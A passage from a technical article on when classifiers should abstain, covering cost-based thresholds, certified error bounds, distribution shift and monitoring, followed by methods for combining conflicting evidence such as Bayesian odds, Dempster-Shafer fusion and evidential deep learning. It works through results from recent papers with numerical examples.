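A selective classifier is one that may decline to answer. It consists of an ordinary classifier f, a score g(x) for how far to trust its answer on input x, and a threshold τ. It answers when g(x) is at least τ and abstains otherwise. The usual score is the classifier's confidence. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = share of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ

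selective error = share of wrong answers among the inputs with g(x) ≥ τ

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the selective error. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured this trade-off on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, received 15 to 18 frames of each video, chose one of five answers and stated its confidence.

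| Threshold | Coverage | Selective error | Answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 withholds 105 answers. Based on the error rates, about 52 of them were wrong and 53 were right, so the change removes three-quarters of the errors and a quarter of the right answers.

### When an answer is worth the risk

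In 1970 C. K. Chow derived the best rule for making this trade. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, an abstention costs A, and the answer is right with probability p. Answering then costs (1 − p)E on average, so the system should answer only if

(1 − p)E < A, which is the same as p > 1 − A/E

If an insurer loses 400 euros on a wrongly classified claim and pays 50 euros to have a person review one, the confidence threshold is 1 − 50/400, or 87.5%. Accepting the classifier's answer costs an average of 20 euros at 95% confidence, which is less than a review, and 80 euros at 80% confidence, which is more.

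The rule works only if p is the true probability. The overconfident classifier in the first section reported 90% confidence but was right 74% of the time. With the insurer's costs, it would answer every case at an average cost of 104 euros, more than twice the 50 euros a review costs.

When some errors also do more harm than others, each answer needs its own threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim does more harm than wrongly refuting one. If the penalty is 1,000 for false support, 200 for false refutation and 100 for abstaining, a system should answer "supported" only when the claim has more than a 90% chance of being true, and "refuted" only when it has less than a 50% chance. Abdaljalil and colleagues set the penalty for abstaining to zero. The rule then never allows an answer that might be wrong,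 so they need a separate requirement on coverage.

### The best possible curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

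A classifier that is right 80% of the time could ideally answer 80% of inputs without a mistake, or 90% of them with an accuracy of 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%. Real classifiers fall below this curve. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources:

- Bayes noise: the Bayes error on the accepted cases, which no classifier could avoid.
- Approximation error: the model is too weak to find the best answer that the evidence allows.
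- Ranking error: the score puts some cases with a low chance of being right ahead of cases with a higher chance.
- Statistical noise: a finite sample gives an inexact threshold and an inexact measurement. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.
- Practical slack: training stopped short of the best solution, or the data have shifted.

The silently flipped readings in the first section are a case of pure Bayes noise. Accuracy was 74% at any coverage, while the ideal curve reaches 100% at 74% coverage. No score computed from the reading could close that 26-point gap. The ideal curve ranks cases with hindsight, so falling far short of it doesn't prove that a better classifier is possible.

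The five terms add up to an upper bound on the shortfall, but they overlap, so they are not shares of it. The printed formula for approximation error also needs a correction, after which the bound holds. The formula should compare the chance that the model's answer is right with the probability of the more likely class, but it uses the probability of class 1. For a model that always answers 1 when class 1 has a 10% chance, the printed formula gives an approximation error of zero and the bound comes to 10 points, while the actual shortfall at 10% coverage is 90 points.

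Noise made a large difference in a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The test used agreement between people and language models to sort the questions from easiest to noisiest. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model, the area between the ideal and actual curves was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Some of this difference arises because a model that makes few errors has few to rank wrongly.

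### Why rescaling confidence barely helps

Engineers often correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's probabilities after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. This can lower a stated confidence of 90% to 74% when the model is right only 74% of the time.

However, if the rescaling keeps all cases in the same order, the most trusted half stays the same, so accuracy at 50% coverage, or at any other coverage, can't change. Rescaling changes which point on the curve a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to. That matters for Chow's rule, which requires real probabilities, but it doesn't help the system separate right answers from wrong ones.

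Temperature scaling never changes the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes, and rarely does when there are three or more. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, raising T from 1 to 3 changes the confidences of two cases from 57.6% and 51.2% to 41.1% and 42.8%, which reverses their order. On a set of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the confidences more accurate but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because a case moves down the order when the networks disagree about it. This takes five times as much computation as using one network.

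Adding signals to a risk score can make it worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that was right on 92.9% of small pictures in ten classes, then measured how often a score ranked a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, did so 92.3% of the time. Combining entropy with top-class probability and the picture's distance from typical examples of its predicted class lowered this to 88.1%. The test covered only one network and one dataset, and other distance measures may do better.

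### What a statistical guarantee needs

A hospital may want a guarantee that at most 10% of the answers it receives are wrong. A low error rate on a test sample doesn't establish this, because the rate may be low by chance. Gogulapati therefore distinguishes the target error rate, an upper bound on the true error rate calculated from a sample, and the error rate later observed. Only the upper bound can be used to certify a threshold.

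To calculate it, the developers first freeze the classifier and its score and fix a list of candidate thresholds. They then label a fresh random sample from the population that the system will serve. If the system answers n of the sampled cases at some threshold and gets k of them wrong, the threshold passes when

P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ) ≤ γ

Here α is the error limit, γ is the accepted risk of a false certificate, and Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent answers that are each wrong with probability α. The threshold passes if the probability of seeing so few errors at an error rate of α is no more than γ. With α at 10% and γ at 5%, developers need at least 29 answers to certify a threshold, even if all of them are right, because the chance of 29 right answers in a row at a 10% error rate is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. If they certify fifty groups of cases at once and divide the 5% risk equally,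 each group has a risk limit of 0.1% and needs at least 66 answers.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many examples are needed when the system does make errors. The table assumes a 10% error limit, a 5% risk that any certificate is false, and an 80% chance that a given group gets its certificate. The last column counts only labelled cases that the system would answer.

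| True selective error | Groups | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 |
| 5% | 50 | 450 |
| 5% | 500 | 600 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 |

The number of labelled examples needed depends much less on the number of groups than on the distance between the true error rate and the limit. For fifty groups, cutting that distance from five percentage points to one raises the total from 22,500 labelled answers to about 670,000. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, which accounts for a factor of about 25, and the rest of the increase comes from the greater variability of a higher error rate. It may therefore never be possible to prove that a system meets its target if it does so by only a small margin.

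A single certificate for all cases lets the system answer more of them, but it can hide a group in which the system does badly, such as the patients with pleural conditions described earlier. In four applications, with one fixed model in each, Priye and colleagues measured how much separate certificates reduced the share of cases the system could answer. The table shows the share answered under a certificate.

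| Task | Accuracy without abstaining | 80% precision, one group | 80% precision, separate groups | 90% precision, one group | 90% precision, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by an AI agent (4 groups) | 83% | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation (5 groups) | 89% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesions (7 groups) | 86% | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommendations (18 groups) | 76% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

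Precision here is the share of the answers given that are right. The agent used Qwen2.5-14B, an old and fairly small language model, so a current agent would probably lose less coverage.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, which applies to a set of classes. For each example in a labelled sample, the developers compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right class. They then find the value q that 90% of these results don't exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new input, the system returns every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If the input comes from the same population as the sample, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right class.

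A system could answer only when this set contains a single class, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 inputs get a single class, which is right for 400 of them, and the other 500 get two classes that always include the right one. The sets contain the right class 90% of the time, but the single answers are right only 80% of the time.

### When the population changes

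All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled sample. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention where that assumption fails, using the tumour images from Camelyon17's unfamiliar hospital. The actual accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the ideal one, so abstaining set the difficult images aside less effectively. Lower overall accuracy explains part of this wider gap. Even with a random ranking, the gap is at most 5 points for a classifier with 5% errors, but it can reach 30 points for one with 30% errors.

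*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified thresholds under nine shifts, including new subjects, new class frequencies and reworded options. Two small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, chose among fixed options. With three training runs for each model, there were 27 tests per rule. The target was a selective error of at most 10%.

| Rule for answering | Model | Tests above 10% error | Average coverage | Average error |
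|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 0.6B | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 0.6B | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| Conformal set with one option | 0.6B | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 4B | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 4B | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Conformal set with one option | 4B | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

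The learned score also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. The number of options probably matters because a probability of 60% means something different with 4 options than with 77. The tests reuse the same questions across training runs, so the counts are only a rough guide.

With a stricter limit of 5%, Saeed and colleagues' full system answered 0% of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. It stayed within the limit only because it hardly ever answered. In some conditions, no threshold could have helped. On banking requests and financial news, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

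Priye and colleagues studied two kinds of shift separately, using requests to a virtual assistant and a target precision of 0.90. In one experiment, they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's range from about 6% in the ordinary data to 30%, and precision under the old threshold fell to 0.753. Reweighting the labelled sample to match the exact new frequencies raised precision to 0.935, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests. When they reweighted with estimated frequencies instead, it answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 0.867, below the target.

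In the other experiment, the requests stayed the same, but some confident answers that had been right became wrong, as they would if a company changed its policies. Reweighting can't help because the inputs contain no sign of the change. When the change affected 5% of such answers, new labels restored precision to 0.913 with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, the procedure certified nothing and the assistant abstained on every request. That may well be the right result, since no threshold can give 90% precision once more than a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong.

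### Unfamiliar inputs and insufficient ones

An input can be unlike the training data and still contain enough evidence for an answer. For example, a network could recognise most of the "vertical lines" pictures in LAION-C after training on that distortion. An input can also resemble the training data but contain too little evidence, such as a well-lit photograph of a road sign blocked by a lorry. Training can't fix this, so the classifier needs another photograph.

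Distance from known examples measures unfamiliarity, so it is a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. In Gogulapati's experiment, distance alone ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 82% of the time, but Saeed and colleagues found that it did little better than chance at predicting errors under shift. Distance was misleading in both directions, because some unusual requests were easy and some ordinary-looking exam questions got confident wrong answers.

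The study's clearest test of insufficient evidence removed the correct option from each question, so every possible answer was wrong. The distance measure flagged none of these questions, because their text was unchanged. The full system abstained on only about 40% of them with either model, and for the larger model that share ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

Ortiz's video study tested how Gemini handles insufficient evidence by removing frames. When Gemini received six frames instead of 15 to 18, its average stated confidence fell only from 83.2% to 80.4%, and its median stayed at 90%. Ortiz concludes from this that the model didn't detect when it lacked evidence.

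That comparison is too harsh. Frames of the same short video repeat much of the same information, so confidence should fall about as much as accuracy does, whatever the number of frames. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points (the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%), and confidence fell by 2.8 points. At the threshold of 0.71, the selective error stayed at about 9% while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, which is how a useful threshold should behave when the evidence gets worse.

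A second experiment supports Ortiz's conclusion better. The model received six frames from only one half of each video, either the first or the second, and its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it gave to the five answer letters.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% |
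| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% |

The model gave about 15 and 11 fewer right answers out of 300 when half of the video was missing, and its confidence hardly changed. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Developers could run the same check on a current model by removing the part of the input that contains the answer and seeing whether confidence falls, much as Saxena and colleagues did when they asked questions without the picture.

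The same problem arises in text when systems assess scientific claims. Abdaljalil and colleagues had six language models split each claim or question into conditions, and a separate model scored how strongly the evidence supported and contradicted each condition. The system calculated the difference between the two scores for each essential condition and used the largest difference as its confidence. It abstained when its confidence was below a threshold.

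They report that abstaining often halved the error rate, but their tables don't support this when the model still answers most questions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, dropping the least confident fifth of the answers raised the error rate among the rest for all six models. With GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. One possible reason is that the confidence score reflects only the most clear-cut condition, so strong support for one part of a question can hide a lack of evidence for another.

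On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to 51% at 80% coverage. But a version of the system that always answered "not enough information" scored 100%, and a version that had to support or refute every claim scored 0%, so "not enough information" was the right label for every tested claim. The test can't show whether the system distinguishes sufficient from insufficient evidence, because it included no claims with sufficient evidence.

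The confidence score also treats missing evidence and contradictory evidence the same way. The difference between a condition's support and contradiction scores is zero whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.05. Someone needs to weigh the evidence in the first case and find more in the second.

### Can recalibration and monitoring repair the problem?

Engineers who expect the population to change can monitor the system and recalibrate it after an alarm. This works well for some changes. Saeed and colleagues ran their models on 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 shifted ones. Their best distance and risk monitors detected new subjects and new classes in 97% to 100% of runs, after an average of 2 to 13 cases. They almost never detected a change in class frequencies, because each case still looked ordinary. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted classes detected that change in 95%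 of runs with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 cases. It raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of runs without a shift.

An alarm doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues' system responded to one by switching to a stricter threshold, and they compared it with a simpler system that kept its threshold. On exam questions after the shift, the switching system made more than 10% errors in 44% of runs with the smaller model, compared with 98% for the simpler system. With the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. On requests with new classes, the switching system did worse with the smaller model. Its coverage was 5%, compared with 14% for the simpler system, and it exceeded the error limit in 38% of runs, compared with 20%.

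Monitoring is slowest for concept shift, which only new labels can reveal. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of confident right answers became wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how slowly spot checks can reveal a rise in errors. Suppose the error rate among answers rises from 5% to 7.5%, and staff check one answer in twenty. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 checked answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By then the system has given about 10,800 answers, with about 270 extra errors. Checking more answers would shorten the delay, but it would use up labour that the classifier was supposed to save.

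Recalibration and monitoring can therefore bring a system's error rate back under control, after a delay, if enough new labels are available. They can't restore its former coverage when the evidence has become less informative, because a well-calibrated system then has to abstain more often.

### Who decides the remaining cases?

The value of abstaining depends on what happens to the withheld cases, but none of these studies followed them to a final decision. In Ortiz's baseline, the threshold of 0.71 withheld 105 of the 296 answers, about as many right as wrong. If a person answers those 105 questions with 80% accuracy, total errors across all 296 fall from 70 to 39. If nobody does, users are left without answers to them.

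A reviewer who receives the same poor evidence may do no better than the model. An expert may be able to read an input that is merely unfamiliar, but if the evidence is insufficient, the reviewer needs more of it, such as the rest of the video, a second scan or a more recent record. A system that abstains should therefore send the reviewer whatever it can about the reason, along with the case. Reviewers also need enough time, since a shift that cuts coverage from 90% to 45% gives them more than five times as many cases.

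Abstention can also burden some groups more than others. A system that answers 80% of cases overall might answer 90% of cases in a group that makes up four-fifths of the population and only 40% in the remaining fifth. The smaller group would then wait longer for decisions, even if the answers it received were just as accurate. The system's performance is also harder to certify for small groups, because they supply fewer labelled examples. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately defer people it would rather not serve and use the system's uncertainty as an excuse. They recommend reporting results separately for each group and documenting what happens to deferred cases.

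## How should conflicting evidence be combined?

A classifier doesn't always have to abstain when its sources contradict each other, because some sources are more reliable than others. Suppose four news sites report on whether a bridge is open or closed, and the two were equally likely beforehand. Three of the sites are each right 80% of the time and report that it is open. The fourth is right 95% of the time and reports that it is closed.

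### Multiplying the odds

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A after a set of reports is P(reports | A) P(A) / P(reports). Dividing this by the same expression for B cancels P(reports). If the sources err independently, the probability of all the reports is the product of their separate probabilities, so

P(A | reports) / P(B | reports) = P(A) / P(B) × product over sources i of P(report i | A) / P(report i | B)

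"Independently" means that, once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by one source makes a mistake by another no more likely. Each of the weaker sites contributes 0.8/0.2, or 4. The fourth site would report B 5% of the time if A were true and 95% of the time if B were true, so it contributes 1/19. From even odds, the result is

4 × 4 × 4 × 1/19 = 64/19

which gives A a probability of 77%. Two of the weaker sites would not have been enough, since odds of 16 to 19 give A only 46%. The starting odds matter too. If the bridge is closed nine days in ten, the odds become 64 to 171 and A has a probability of 27%.

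If the three sites instead all copied one agency story, which had an 80% chance of being right, they count as a single source. The odds of A are then 4 to 19, and its probability falls to 17%. The verdict reverses even though the classifier reads the same four reports in both cases. Only the evidence lineage, the path from an original observation to each report, is different.

Even a small chance of copying can cancel the majority's lead. Let c be the probability, before anyone reads the reports, that the three sites share one story. Together they then contribute

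(0.8c + 0.512(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.008(1 − c))

where 0.512 and 0.008 are the chances that three independent sites are all right or all wrong. This equals 19 when c is about 0.107, so an 11% chance of copying brings the odds back to even. Three independent sites rarely make the same mistake, so most of the risk comes from one mistake that all three repeat.

### Keeping ignorance apart from doubt

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents these two situations differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, set out the basic definitions. A mass function m divides one unit of belief among sets of answers, which may contain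 one answer or several. Mass on the set {A, B} means "A or B, with no indication which". For any set S,

belief in S = sum of m(X) over all sets X contained in S

plausibility of S = sum of m(X) over all sets X that overlap S

In Shafer's example, a witness called Betty testifies that a tree fell on a car. Judea Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, interprets belief in her claim as the probability that the evidence proves it. If Betty has an 80% chance of being reliable, her testimony proves the claim with probability 0.8 and otherwise proves nothing. The claim then has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. The opposite claim has a belief of 0, because nothing supports it, and a plausibility of 0.2.

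Dempster's rule combines two mass functions by multiplying each mass in one by each mass in the other. Every product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common:

m(S) = [sum of m₁(X) m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∩ Y = S] / (1 − K)

K, the conflict, is the sum of the products for pairs of sets that have no answer in common. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest.

For the bridge, the result depends on what happens when a site fails. Suppose each of the three weaker sites puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and the fourth puts 0.95 on B and 0.05 on A. Dempster's rule then gives A the same 77% as before. If each site instead puts its leftover mass on {A, B}, as in Betty's case, A gets 86%, B gets 13% and about 1% stays undecided. The second version assumes more accurate sites, because an unreliable site can still be right by luck. Both versions assume the sites are independent.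 If the three weaker sites copied one story, the second version gives 17% to A and 79% to B.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis they have in common, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products count as conflict, so the total conflict, K, is 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so the tumour is treated as certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that such a result can be completely independent of the numbers being combined. If each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million, it would still come out as certain.

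Multiplying probabilities in the Bayesian way gives the same answer if the three diagnoses were equally likely beforehand. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. No other evidence can then raise either probability above zero, so the tumour is the only diagnosis left.

Discounting removes the zeros. To discount a source by 10%, multiply its masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on the set of all answers. The first doctor then has 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 undecided. The products that don't conflict are

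- meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- concussion: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- tumour: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- undecided: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing by their total, 0.1901, gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each, the tumour 1% and "undecided" 5%. A discount of only 1% still gives the two main diagnoses 49% each, and even one part in 10,000 lowers the tumour from certainty to 34%. The strange result therefore depends on treating both doctors as infallible.

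Other researchers changed the rule instead of the inputs. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several alternative rules on a version of the example in which the doctors are 90% sure. The table shows the results of these rules on the 99% version.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |
| Dempster, after a 10% discount | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% on all three together |
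| Smets | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% on none of the three |
| Yager | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% on all three together |
| Dubois and Prade | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 98.01% on "meningitis or concussion", 1.98% on pairs with a tumour |

Smets's rule treats conflict as a sign that the true diagnosis may not be on the list. Yager's rule treats it as complete ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule treats it as support for "either meningitis or concussion", which is more useful to a hospital because it could order a test to distinguish the two.

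The theory's defenders attribute the problem to the inputs. According to the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result came more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from Dempster's rule. When the page remodels the problem as a small network, the same rule gives a realistic result. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* lists the independence of the inputs and the reliability of their sources among the points people often misunderstand.

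Critics replied in *DSmT* that Haenni had solved a modified example and left the original problem open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting is an ad hoc repair made after a bad result has appeared, and argues that the theory offers no way to tell beforehand whether to trust a result. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine two such inputs, and report that its output contradicts Dempster's rule. However, the circuit shows only what one way of merging signals produces, and the dispute is about whether doctors' opinions should be merged that way.

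The defenders have the better case on Zadeh's example, since real doctors make mistakes and a model should allow for them. A discount based on a doctor's past diagnoses isn't ad hoc. But the critics are right that Dempster's rule cannot supply the discount, and the 10% used above was an assumption.

### Several views of one object

Neural classifiers use these ideas to combine "views", which are different descriptions of the same object, such as a photograph of a meal and a written review of it. Many of them rely on evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. With S = K + e₁ + … + e_K,

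belief in class k = e_k / S

uncertainty u = K / S

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

The evidence works like a count of past observations. The values e_k + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes and evidence of 18 for A and 0 for B, S is (18 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 20, so the belief in A is 90%, the uncertainty is 10% and the probability of A is 95%. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 100% and each class has a probability of 50%.

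Trusted Multi-View Classification (TMC), a method from 2021, trains one such network for each view and combines the outputs with Dempster's rule. Xu, Si and colleagues objected in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) that the uncertainty then falls with every added view, even a conflicting one. In their example, two people watch someone draw coloured balls from a box. One is colour-blind, but nobody knows which. If one reports a red ball and the other a green one, combining their reports should not reduce the uncertainty.

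For two views with beliefs b and b′ and uncertainties u and u′, their rule is

combined belief in class k = (b_k u′ + b′_k u) / (u + u′)

combined uncertainty = 2uu′ / (u + u′)

Xu and colleagues' rule for combining two views is equivalent to averaging their evidence, so a noisy view that produces little evidence has little influence. They also trained the networks to agree on ordinary examples by penalising a conflict score. The score multiplies the difference between the two views' probabilities by (1 − u)(1 − u′), where u and u′ are the views' uncertainties, so disagreement counts most when both views are confident.

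The researchers tested the method on six datasets with two to six views each. To create conflicts, they added noise to some views and replaced others with views from a different class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these conflicting test sets.

| Dataset | TMC, with Dempster's rule | Best earlier method | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
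| Birds (CUB) | 73.4 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Human actions (HMDB) | 47.2 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
| Scenes (Scene15) | 42.3 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Faces (PIE) | 61.7 | 68.2 | 84.0 |

On ordinary test sets, the method beat the best earlier one by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It differs from TMC in both the combination rule and the training penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much the averaging rule contributed.

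The uncertainty formula also has a weakness, because it doesn't include a measure of disagreement. Suppose two views each have 90% belief in one class and 10% uncertainty.

| Rule | Both views support A | One supports A, the other B |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 99% belief in A, 1% uncertainty | 47% belief in each, 5% uncertainty |
| Averaging the evidence | 90% belief in A, 10% uncertainty | 45% belief in each, 10% uncertainty |

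Averaging keeps the uncertainty from falling below 10% when the views conflict, but the uncertainty is also 10% when they agree. It rises only if the new view is more uncertain than the old one. A system that abstains when uncertainty is high would therefore miss a direct conflict between two confident views. Both the even split between the classes and the conflict score would reveal that conflict.

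### Confidence on different scales

The averaging rule also assumes that a given amount of evidence means the same thing in every view. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, show that training each view's network separately does not ensure this. Suppose one network gives evidence of 3 for A and 1 for B, and another gives 30 and 10. Both favour A by three to one, but their uncertainties are 33% and 5%. Training rewards each network for right answers but does not put their evidence on a common scale. In a small experiment, changing only the depth of one network changed how much evidence it produced from the same input.

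Their remedy is a separate network, called a router, that examines all the views together and weights each view's evidence. They compared it with 15 other methods on 14 datasets. On the seven datasets in the main comparison, it was at least as accurate as the best competitor, and up to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. On six datasets, it was on average 0.9 points more accurate than the best alternative that weighted each view by its own uncertainty. These alternatives included versions that first calibrated or normalised the views' outputs.

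The router mainly learned which views are accurate in general, and less about which view to trust in a particular conflict. Across views, its average weights had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy, but across individual cases, the correlation between a view's weight and whether that view was right was only 0.18.

The same experiments showed that averaging can be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues' method was right 98.0% of the time but had a calibration error of 64.9%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can explain very little of the gap, so the method's confidence must have been far too low, probably because averaging doesn't raise confidence when several views agree. TMC had the same accuracy and a calibration error of 13.3%. The router's calibration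 error averaged 18.2% over eight datasets, compared with 26.5% for the next best method, but was still 52.5% on faces.

### Counting the same view twice

*Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies neural classifiers that combine sources which aren't independent, like news stories copied from one another. For example, two cameras that face the same way may both show a clear road while a third shows a cyclist. If the system treats the first two as independent, their evidence can outweigh the third's.

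To test this, Wang and colleagues added up to four duplicate views to four datasets. A duplicate contains no new information, so accuracy should not change. With four duplicates, the average accuracy of Xu and colleagues' method fell by 33.0 points. Two newer methods lost 7.5 and 9.7 points, another lost 35.7, and Wang and colleagues' method, CAFE, lost 3.4.

CAFE measures how much the evidence from two views differs, then discounts views that closely resemble each other. As with the doctors, the discount moves belief into uncertainty. A second network then weights the results for each case. On six datasets without added duplicates, CAFE averaged 90.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the best competitor, and its calibration error was 7.0%, compared with 18.9%. Most of the accuracy gain came from Scene15, where CAFE led by 7.4 points, while its lead on the other five datasets ranged from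 0.1 to 1.9 points.

However, similar evidence doesn't prove that one view depends on another. Three news sites that independently report the truth about the bridge will also give identical reports. When two views have identical evidence, CAFE's discount removes all the belief that one passes to the other, whether the second copied the first or confirmed it independently. The test with duplicates doesn't expose this problem, because whenever two views in it were identical, one was a copy of the other.

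These three papers all come from Xidian University and share an author, Cai Xu, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

### Whether the uncertainty measures ignorance

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that u does not measure how little a network knows, although these methods treat it as if it does. They proved that several common training methods push the network towards a fixed target, however much training data there is. For a familiar input, a network that reaches this target has S = K + 1/λ, where the developer sets λ to control how strongly training discourages large amounts of evidence. With ten classes, u is 50% if λ is 0.1 and 9% if λ is 0.01.

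Ignorance should shrink as a network learns from more examples. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, accuracy rose with more data, but the networks' reported ignorance hardly changed. They conclude that evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs but do not really measure uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the resulting measures as relative rather than absolute. A network's u can then help rank inputs from familiar to strange, but it is not the probability that the network's evidence is uninformative, which Dempster's rule needs.

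Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) partly defend u in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They accept that u doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, but argue that it instead measures the spread of the class probabilities for a given input. When S is large, a standard measure of this spread is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), so it rises and falls with u. The two also moved together in their experiments, but this is weak support because both are calculated from the same network output. Their better evidence is that u rose as they added noise, snow and other corruptions to images. This makes u useful for giving a damaged view less weight, but doesn't show that its value is accurate.

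*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) also treats evidential uncertainty as a useful heuristic. Shen and colleagues propose a solution that requires more computation. They train many networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's estimated epistemic uncertainty does shrink with more data, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs and identifying wrong answers.

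### Estimating reliability and dependence

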